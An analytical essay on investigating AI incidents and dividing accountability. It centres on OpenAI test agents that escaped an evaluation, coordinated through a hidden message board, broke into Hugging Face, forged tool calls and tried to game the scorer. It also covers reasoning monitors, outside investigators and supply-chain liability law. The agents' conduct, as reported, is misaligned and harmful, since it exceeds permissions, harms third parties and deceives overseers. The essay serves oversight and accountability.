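Companies worry that outside assessors will expose their secrets, and the same worry applies to investigators, who may also see personal information in the training data. Having investigators work on the company's premises limits leaks, but it makes them dependent on the company's computers and staff, and makes their findings harder for others to check.

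METR's questions about "motives" are open to a different criticism, because an investigator may read human intentions into a model's text. They are easier to defend as questions about behaviour. If the misconduct stops in replays when investigators remove the reward for a high score, but not when they remove the chance of detection, that is useful evidence whether or not the model has motives in the human sense. It is harder to test whether the model would have done something worse, because a model may recognise a staged scenario and behave better in it.

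The plan's largest weakness is that companies can decline it or set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of one METR review, which was an assessment rather than an investigation of an incident. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. The public may never learn that a company used a veto, which is also the drawback of the silent withdrawals that METR's four-company report allowed.

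## The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face: one incident followed from warning to investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack.

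The table assigns each step to one or more of the four safety tasks. Most dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and all times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | Warning | Worked, but did not reach the people who later needed it |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to an evaluation but leave it running | Warning and assessment | Warning worked, assessment failed |
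| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have administrator rights, and rebuild the server | Mitigation | Partial |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations | Assessment | Failed |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, and OpenAI does not notice | Warning | Failed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off | Warning and mitigation | Worked, but late |
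| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Warning to others | Worked, but OpenAI did not see the connection |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 and starts stopping the runs at 17:37 | Warning, assessment and mitigation | Worked after five and a half hours |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | Root-cause analysis | Worked |

### Three warnings before the break-in

The first warning came about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team noticed the message board activity and the internet access. The leaders who handled the 5 July security incident still did not know about the board or what the agents' messages to one another meant.

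On 27 June the responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but alerts about hacking are easy to dismiss during a test of hacking, even though knowing where the activity came from did not make it safe.

The alert of 5 July followed an outage caused by the agents' heavy traffic. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route by which agents had gained administrator rights. These steps were sensible, but they addressed only a flaw in one piece of software. The models and the test stayed the same, so the agents had the same reasons to look for another way out. They were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart, and soon had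 a new message board. If OpenAI had first run a small batch of the same tasks under close observation, it would probably have found the repair inadequate.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The evaluations were designed to bring out dangerous abilities, yet they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and less monitoring than its internal coding assistants. A monitor would have found plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning, because some wrote openly that the attack was unauthorised or unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to take part, but none that alerted staff.

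In that summary, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report uses "could have" instead, which leaves open whether anyone made a mistake. Neither document discusses staffing, although the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends.

### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, but they had read private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

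Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. A summary by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access and about 58 hours after the first breach at 04:38 on 11 July. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the company had not combined them or raised their severity in time, a weakness much like OpenAI's. The attack was busiest on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

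Luck also limited the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest about a day and a half later, when the attack was already winding down.

### The models that refused to help the responders

The responders then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. According to noze, the models included Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). With it, the analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed on the company's own computers.

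Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an emergency. Providers could also help by approving responders in advance, since a filter cannot reliably distinguish a defender from an attacker using only the log they submit. The outside investigators at OpenAI later had the same problem with one of OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI gave them a version without the filter. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with its providers.

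### How the two companies matched their evidence

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned accounts on an internal server and had no obvious link to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. According to Simon Willison's timeline, which is based on an OpenAI talk, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation.

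Each company had evidence that the other lacked, and a week passed between the lockout and the match. OpenAI could probably have made the match sooner by searching its agents' records for Hugging Face's name on 16 July. It might then have stopped the agents before 19 July, when they gained administrator access to part of its own research infrastructure. Developers could run such a search whenever a victim reports an attack by AI agents.

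OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version still in use. A company can't stop a model quickly without a complete list of where it is running, and OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by model or task.

Hugging Face had no power to demand more information from OpenAI. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly called on OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

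### Testing OpenAI's claim about its monitors

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, uses tools during training or evaluation. OpenAI claims its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI improved the monitors' detection of these behaviours after studying the incident, so that incident is a weak test of them. A better test would leave the monitors unchanged and run them on cases that nobody had used to improve them, such as escapes staged by a separate team. It should also include many ordinary runs, because OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim.

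Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the page, and they had left the evaluation running after an alert two weeks before the breach. Suppose a monitor pages staff in time in 90 per cent of dangerous cases, and they stop the run in half of those. This prevents harm in 45 per cent of dangerous cases. Improving the monitor to 99 per cent would raise that to only 49.5 per cent, while keeping the original monitor and having staff stop the run in 90 per cent of the cases they are paged about would raise it to 81 per cent.

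### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This changes the default from "continue unless danger is shown" to "pause unless safety is shown".

The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection. With another 30 minutes to decide, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03. However, they did not link the alert to ExploitGym until later, so they might not have known which runs to pause.

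Whether the rule would have led to a pause on 27 June depended on what staff counted as a false alert. The alert was accurate, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But staff who had traced the activity to an authorised evaluation might well have classed it as a false alarm. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring evidence that the agents stayed within their permissions. OpenAI also decides which alerts count as "most severe", and a serious alert with a low rating would not trigger the rule.

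Unannounced drills with planted alerts would test whether staff follow it. Some alerts should have an innocent-sounding explanation, some should come at a weekend, and OpenAI should measure the time until the last affected agent has stopped. If staff paused in time in all 29 of 29 drills, OpenAI could be 95 per cent confident that they would do so at least 90 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). An outside auditor could also review the real alerts after which staff let a run continue.

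### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let in three researchers who were not on its payroll: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave the team the contents of the main message board, access to nine of its researchers, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

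Wijk and colleagues also describe the limits of their investigation. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them requested by OpenAI. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective or how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The team stated at the top of its report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

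The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not replay the incident with that model, and such replays are an important part of METR's general proposal for these investigations.

### What the agents were trying to learn

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was their search for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have passed by just submitting the answers.

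The difference affects which fix to choose. If the agents were mainly looking for solutions, hiding the solutions better would help. If they were trying to pass tasks they could not solve properly, they also need an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI's figures support the second fix. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken.

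OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. This suggests the test conditions contributed heavily to the incident. The comparison changed several conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

### A model from the incident as the investigators' assistant

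Three people could not have read the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

The team therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages, which the team could only spot-check. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, where an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, Sol's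 account did not make the deception clear.

The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, highlights their warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. The setup produced errors and leniency similar to those in the earlier experiments, where models checked their own work or that of related models. A model with a different lineage could have reread a sample of the transcripts, and the team could then have examined the passages where it disagreed with Sol. OpenAI could have kept the transcripts confidential by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did.

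### Whether the agents altered the evidence

The transcripts with forged tool calls made up about 7 per cent of the total. All the forgeries the team found were small, obvious tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the full report, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people and that their target was the automatic scorer.

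OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if the monitors use the same transcripts as the investigators, but they are compatible if the monitors use a separate record or if OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it had noticed. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the difference. OpenAI could resolve this by comparing the affected transcripts with a record the agents could not change.

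More skilful tampering might have left no trace. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, because they would have expected to find some attempts that were better than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery. They also think it unlikely that agents altered the message board, though they cannot rule it out. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to change them. If OpenAI had regularly copied the board to a protected location, investigators could have checked for changes.

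### The critics' case and the investigators' reply

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company whose model escaped chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They consider three people and six days inadequate for an incident of this size, though they credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders at all. OpenAI also decides what to do about the findings.

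The timing of the evidence supports their case. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team received a much fuller set on the last visit, and Greenblatt says it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened and of the agents' goals. An investigation that ended after the two planned days would have given the public a less accurate account.

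In their defence, the investigators point out that when they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data. They traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the final set covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant message board activity. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

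The investigators concede much of the critics' argument about incentives. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgements during drafting and redaction. Cotra has written that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access. A stricter team might have refused these terms, but then the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and of the altered records.

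The largest gap concerns OpenAI's decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's report lacks reflection on decision-making and safety culture, and that the outside investigators' report is far more revealing. But the investigators could not fill that gap, because the terms of their investigation excluded how OpenAI had responded. Neither report explains why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

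## Who answers for safety when many providers form one system

OpenAI controlled the model, the test and most of the computers behind the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders knew which company to question. Many businesses that use AI, however, depend on several companies at once. They rent an agent from one supplier, and the agent runs on a second company's model, calls a third's tools and acts on a fourth's servers. Together these parts form an extended system that no single provider fully controls. If it harms someone, the providers may disagree about who should have noticed the danger, who should have stopped it and who should pay.

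### A missed visit with no faulty part

Suppose a home-care company in the EU rents an AI agent to keep its nurses' schedule in order. A small software firm sells the agent, which runs on a large developer's language model. The agent reads bookings through another firm's calendar tool and changes them in a database hosted by a cloud provider. Its jobs include deleting duplicate bookings.

On Monday, the calendar firm releases a new version of its tool. To keep replies short, the tool now leaves out the time of day unless the caller asks for it, and the firm lists this change in the release notes. At 7:00 on Tuesday, the agent reads two bookings for a patient with diabetes, for insulin injections at 8:00 and 18:00. Without the times the bookings look identical, so the agent deletes the later one. No nurse comes in the evening, and the patient ends up in hospital.

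Every provider met its own specification, and each holds only part of the evidence.

| Provider | What its specification required | What its records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar firm | Return bookings in the documented format | A request and a correct reply |
| Model developer | Follow the instructions in the input | Two identical bookings and an instruction to remove duplicates, if it stored the text at all |
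| Agent firm | Delete only bookings that match in every field received | The steps of the run, without the times |
| Cloud provider | Carry out commands from authorised accounts | A valid deletion command and a backup of the deleted booking |
| Care company | Review the agent's changes once a day | One line in a summary that arrived at 20:00, and a patient in hospital |

An investigator has to compare the calendar tool's reply with the cloud provider's backup to discover that the times went missing. Neither firm has any reason to compare them, because neither has recorded an error.

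Reliability targets would not have revealed the problem either. If each of the five providers succeeds on 99.9 per cent of tasks and they fail independently, the whole system succeeds on about 99.5 per cent (0.999⁵). A company with 1,000 tasks a day would have about five daily failures even if every provider met its target. The deleted visit would be in addition to those five, because no provider would count it as a failure.

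### Many hands and limited sight

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it can be difficult or impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, when teams already built programs partly from other organisations' components. She also observed that software vendors claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products did.

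Since then, much software has become a service that its supplier keeps running and can change at any time, as the calendar firm did. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that this makes the problem harder. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The care company knows the agent firm and may know whose model the agent uses, but it may never have heard of the calendar firm. The model developer does not know that its model's output affects anyone's insulin. The chain can also differ from one run to the next if the agent chooses its tools as it works.

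Big cloud providers often serve several parts of the same chain. One provider might host the care company's database, the agent and the model. A single outage could then stop safeguards bought from three firms, a common-cause failure that none of the three contracts mentions.

A risk assessment requires knowledge of how a component was built and how people use it, and often no single company has both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such chains. The missed visit suggests a narrower conclusion, that how much access a company needs depends on the safety task. The agent firm could have prevented the missed visit with advance notice of the new format and a set of test bookings to run against it, without anyone knowing how the developer had trained the model. Explaining an odd decision by the model itself would take far more access.

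Companies can learn more about the rest of the system by keeping better records. Banks have to identify their customers, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI services, so that a model developer would learn that a customer schedules medical care. Agents can also carry their own identity and a credential showing whom they act for and what they may do. ChatGPT's agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can verify where they came from. If every provider recorded the same identifier for the agent's run on Tuesday morning, an investigator could match their logs in minutes. The identifier would show which agent deleted the visit but not why, and it would be useless if a provider had already erased its log.

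### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about such cases are often confused because "responsible" has several meanings. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, separate four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. The calendar firm's change and the agent's deletion both helped to cause the missed visit.
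- Role responsibility means having a duty because of one's job or position. Somebody should have tested the agent with the new version of the tool, but no contract gave anyone that duty.
- Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment.
- Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise.

One kind of responsibility does not imply the others. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having caused it. The calendar firm helped cause the missed visit but may deserve little blame, since it announced the change and did not know that anyone used the tool for insulin.

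Role responsibility is the most useful of the four before an accident, because companies can still change who has which duty. Ryan and colleagues map each duty as a link between an actor and a decision, action or omission, then search the map for gaps, conflicts and duplicates. For the care company, this would have revealed that nobody had a duty to test the agent after a change to one of its tools. The map grows quickly as organisations join, because each pair may need an agreement. Five organisations form 10 pairs, and 20 form 190. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can record every decision that affects safety, so companies should start with the duties whose omission could injure someone.

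### The person who gets the blame

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who absorbs blame for an AI system's output without having created it or, in some cases, understood it. At the care company, this would be the coordinator who approves the daily summary. If the summary lists 400 changes and the coordinator has ten minutes, they can spend 1.5 seconds on each. The summary also lacks the times, so even a careful reader would see only a deleted duplicate. Yet the coordinator's name at the bottom is the easiest evidence for a lawyer to find. In the Uber case, too, the driver was the only person held criminally responsible.

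In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Philip Koopman worries about the opposite outcome, in which no person is accountable. He imagines a shuttle that follows a fixed track on a public road, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. If the driver sets off at a red light and hits someone, the driver is plainly responsible, and the victim can sue the driver's employer.

The company then changes the job in small steps. It moves the driver to a remote centre, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and has software handle most of the lights. Eventually the driver steps in only when the software cannot determine whether a light is red or green. Finally, the company renames the driver a "remote assistant" and announces that the software makes all driving decisions. This last step does not change the equipment, and pressing "go" still sends the shuttle through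 the light.

The new job title could matter a great deal in an American court. The victim of a careless driver can sue for negligence, but if nobody was driving, Koopman argues, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, which is more expensive and harder to do. Koopman, who is not a lawyer, somewhat overstates the companies' protection, because American victims can also claim that a company designed its product or trained its staff negligently. Such claims still depend on evidence from inside the company, while a driver's mistake at a red light is often visible on video. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes the wider practice of obscuring moral responsibility by inserting a technology into a decision.

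Koopman would give a duty of care to anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety. That would help victims, but it could also turn a poorly paid remote assistant into the next liability sink. The law can compensate victims and still protect the assistant by separating compensation from blame. The employer would pay for mistakes staff make in their normal work, and a court would punish only a staff member who had the time, information and power to act differently. By that standard, the care company might owe the patient compensation, but the coordinator would not deserve punishment.

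### One entity answerable for the whole

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have one company, designated in advance, that is answerable for how the vehicle drives itself. This "authorised self-driving entity" is typically the manufacturer or software developer, and it must be of good repute and have enough money and competence to meet its duties. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while it is driving itself. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator has further duties, so a driverless taxi may have two answerable companies. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

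The main advantage of making one company answerable is that the victim, the regulator and the suppliers all know whom to call. That company also has a stronger reason to pay for prevention. Suppose a check on deleted bookings costs €15,000 a year and prevents harm that would cost €50,000 a year on average. A company that bears the whole loss will buy the check. If five companies split the loss equally, the check saves each of them only €10,000 a year, so none of them will buy it alone. They could agree to share the cost, but someone would first have to bring them together.

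The approach fits agents less well than cars because a lead company needs control over its suppliers. A carmaker settles on its parts before the car goes on the road. The agent firm may have a dozen employees and no power to make a large model developer accept its terms. It can gain some control by fixing the versions of its tools and barring the agent from using tools the firm has not tested. The firm would lose some flexibility, but that restriction alone would have prevented the missed visit.

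### Duties divided along the chain

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies in the supply chain of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The system's provider has most of the duties. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on such a system, modifies it substantially or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out the high-risk use. Suppliers of models, tools and other components must agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider, but most free, open-source tools are exempt.

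Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft for giving duties to companies that could not fulfil them while the developer escaped them. The final text addresses part of this criticism by requiring developers to cooperate. But a developer can still avoid much of that work by adding a sentence to its terms that forbids high-risk use.

Dividing duties lets each company do what it is able to do. A model developer can announce changes to its model, an agent firm can limit which tools its agent may call, a customer can decide which actions need a person's approval, and a cloud provider can isolate the agent from other systems. But the list of duties may leave a gap between two companies, as happened with the new calendar format, so someone still has to test the whole system.

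Article 25 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, an agent that schedules home visits would probably not count as high-risk, so the care company would have to get the same promises by contract.

### Liability without proof of fault

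The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps the patient more directly. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

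Under this test, the agent firm loses its best defense, that the agent followed its specification, because a patient is entitled to expect that scheduling software will not cancel an insulin injection over a missing field. The calendar firm could also be liable if a court found its tool defective, though it would cite its release notes in its defense.

Two other rules help people who know little about the companies further along the chain. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Companies liable for the same harm are also jointly liable, so the patient can collect the full sum from any of them. If the patient's losses are €300,000 and the agent firm goes bankrupt and can pay only €100,000, the patient can claim the other €200,000 from another liable company, even if that company contributed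 only a little to the harm. This is hard on a small component maker, but otherwise the loss would fall on the patient, who had no influence over any of the software.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the care company could not recover its lost income or the cost of rebuilding its database. The directive also compensates people after they are harmed but doesn't give anyone the task of preventing harm. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it may also make them reluctant to share records of near misses that a claimant could later use. Reports by investigators of AI accidents could have the same protection as the NTSB's reports, which are kept out of lawsuits for damages.

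### Contracts and insurance

Companies can also settle these questions among themselves. Axios' *AV developers need new contracts to spread risk across supply chain* recommends that carmakers demand warranties covering software performance as well as defects in materials and workmanship. A supplier's promise to cover losses should extend to failures that arise when its product is combined with others, and companies can name one another in their insurance policies. This is the only one of the four remedies that the care company could start using right away, and it can be as specific as the parties like. A clause requiring 30 days' notice of any change in the calendar tool's format would have been enough to prompt a test.

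Bargaining power is the main obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues report that large providers typically offer standard contracts that disclaim liability and let the provider change or withdraw the service. Suppose the care company pays €24,000 a year for the agent, and the contract limits the agent firm's liability to a year's fees. If the care company has to pay the patient €300,000, it can recover at most €24,000 from the agent firm, and it or its insurer must cover the other €276,000. Insurers have little experience of how often agents fail, so they may charge too much or exclude the risk.

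Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to wait while engineers and lawyers argue about which component failed. A similar rule for AI agents would suit physical injuries, where there are few victims and the harm is easy to recognise. It would be harder to apply to a data leak that affects millions of people slightly.

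### Models that never reach the market

Most of these remedies assume that someone has supplied a product to somebody else, but OpenAI says the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that it never placed on the market. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, secure their models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin once a developer places a model on the market.

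The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exemption spares researchers a lot of paperwork, but it rests on the assumption that a model can harm the public only after its release. An agent with internet access could cause harm during a test.

The Commission still has arguments for its authority. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Act's preamble also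 suggests that a model used purely internally is exempt only if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that helps run a commercial service could therefore fall under the Act, but the case is weaker for one that a developer uses only in a hacking test.

The Product Liability Directive has the same gap. Hugging Face was not a customer for the internal model, and as a company it could not claim under the directive anyway. It would have to rely on general laws about negligence and unauthorised access to computers. California's SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules here, since its requirements also apply to internal use.

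Lawmakers could close the gap by basing developers' duties on what a model can do and what it can access. For example, they could require developers to report serious incidents involving any model that exceeds a certain capability level and has access to tools or a network, whether or not the model is for sale. To avoid thousands of reports about harmless experiments, they could limit the rule to the largest developers and to incidents that affect someone outside the company.

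### California's lawsuit and the Commission's inquiries

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack without waiting for such a rule. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. Neither depends on whether the model was on the market. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

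The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The gap between the figures might partly reflect different definitions of an incident. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The financial penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $3.5 million if each of the roughly 700 attacking agents did. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The request for court orders, which is in the headline of Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), probably matters most.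 An order could require particular safeguards, and a court could punish OpenAI for ignoring it.

OpenAI has replied that it is working on the problem and that the lawsuit is about something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This extends the many-hands argument to a whole industry, and it deserves some weight because a court may compare OpenAI's conduct with that of other careful developers. But a common practice can still be careless, and OpenAI already had monitors it did not use on these tests. The nuisance claim may be harder for the state to win, because the attack is over and the state must identify a continuing danger for the court to remove.

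A lawsuit can also produce evidence that a voluntary investigation cannot. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can demand internal messages and ask staff why they let the tests continue on 27 June. But everyone involved now has a reason to say as little as possible.

Other states are using their own powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve documents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one OpenAI "released" in July. OpenAI says the model escaped from an internal test. Whether OpenAI released the model may matter little under a state's consumer law, but it could decide whether the EU's rules apply.

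The European Commission's inquiries cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI, because a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to developers, the office asks, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

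Formal investigations could come next, and Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, expects them in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority. Even if they are right, the companies have to take the requests seriously, because the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

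### Allocating the four tasks for the care company

Courts and regulators will take months or years to settle who pays, but the care company has to decide in advance who acts when a visit disappears from the schedule. It can set the deadlines by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the agent can delete a visit as little as three hours before it is due, and finding a nurse and getting them to the patient takes an hour. The time to harm is then two hours. The table allows 5 minutes for the warning, 30 for assessment and 15 for mitigation, which leaves 70 minutes to spare.

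| Task | Who acts | Who must supply data | How fast | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent firm's monitor reports every deleted medical visit to the care company's duty nurse | The cloud provider sends its log of deletions, and the calendar firm announces changes of format | 5 minutes after a deletion, and 30 days before a change of format | The duty nurse, who treats every alert as real until the records show otherwise |
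| Assessment | The duty nurse compares the deletion with the patient's care plan | The agent firm sends the record of the run, and the cloud provider sends the original booking | 30 minutes | The duty nurse, and deletions stay paused until there is a decision |
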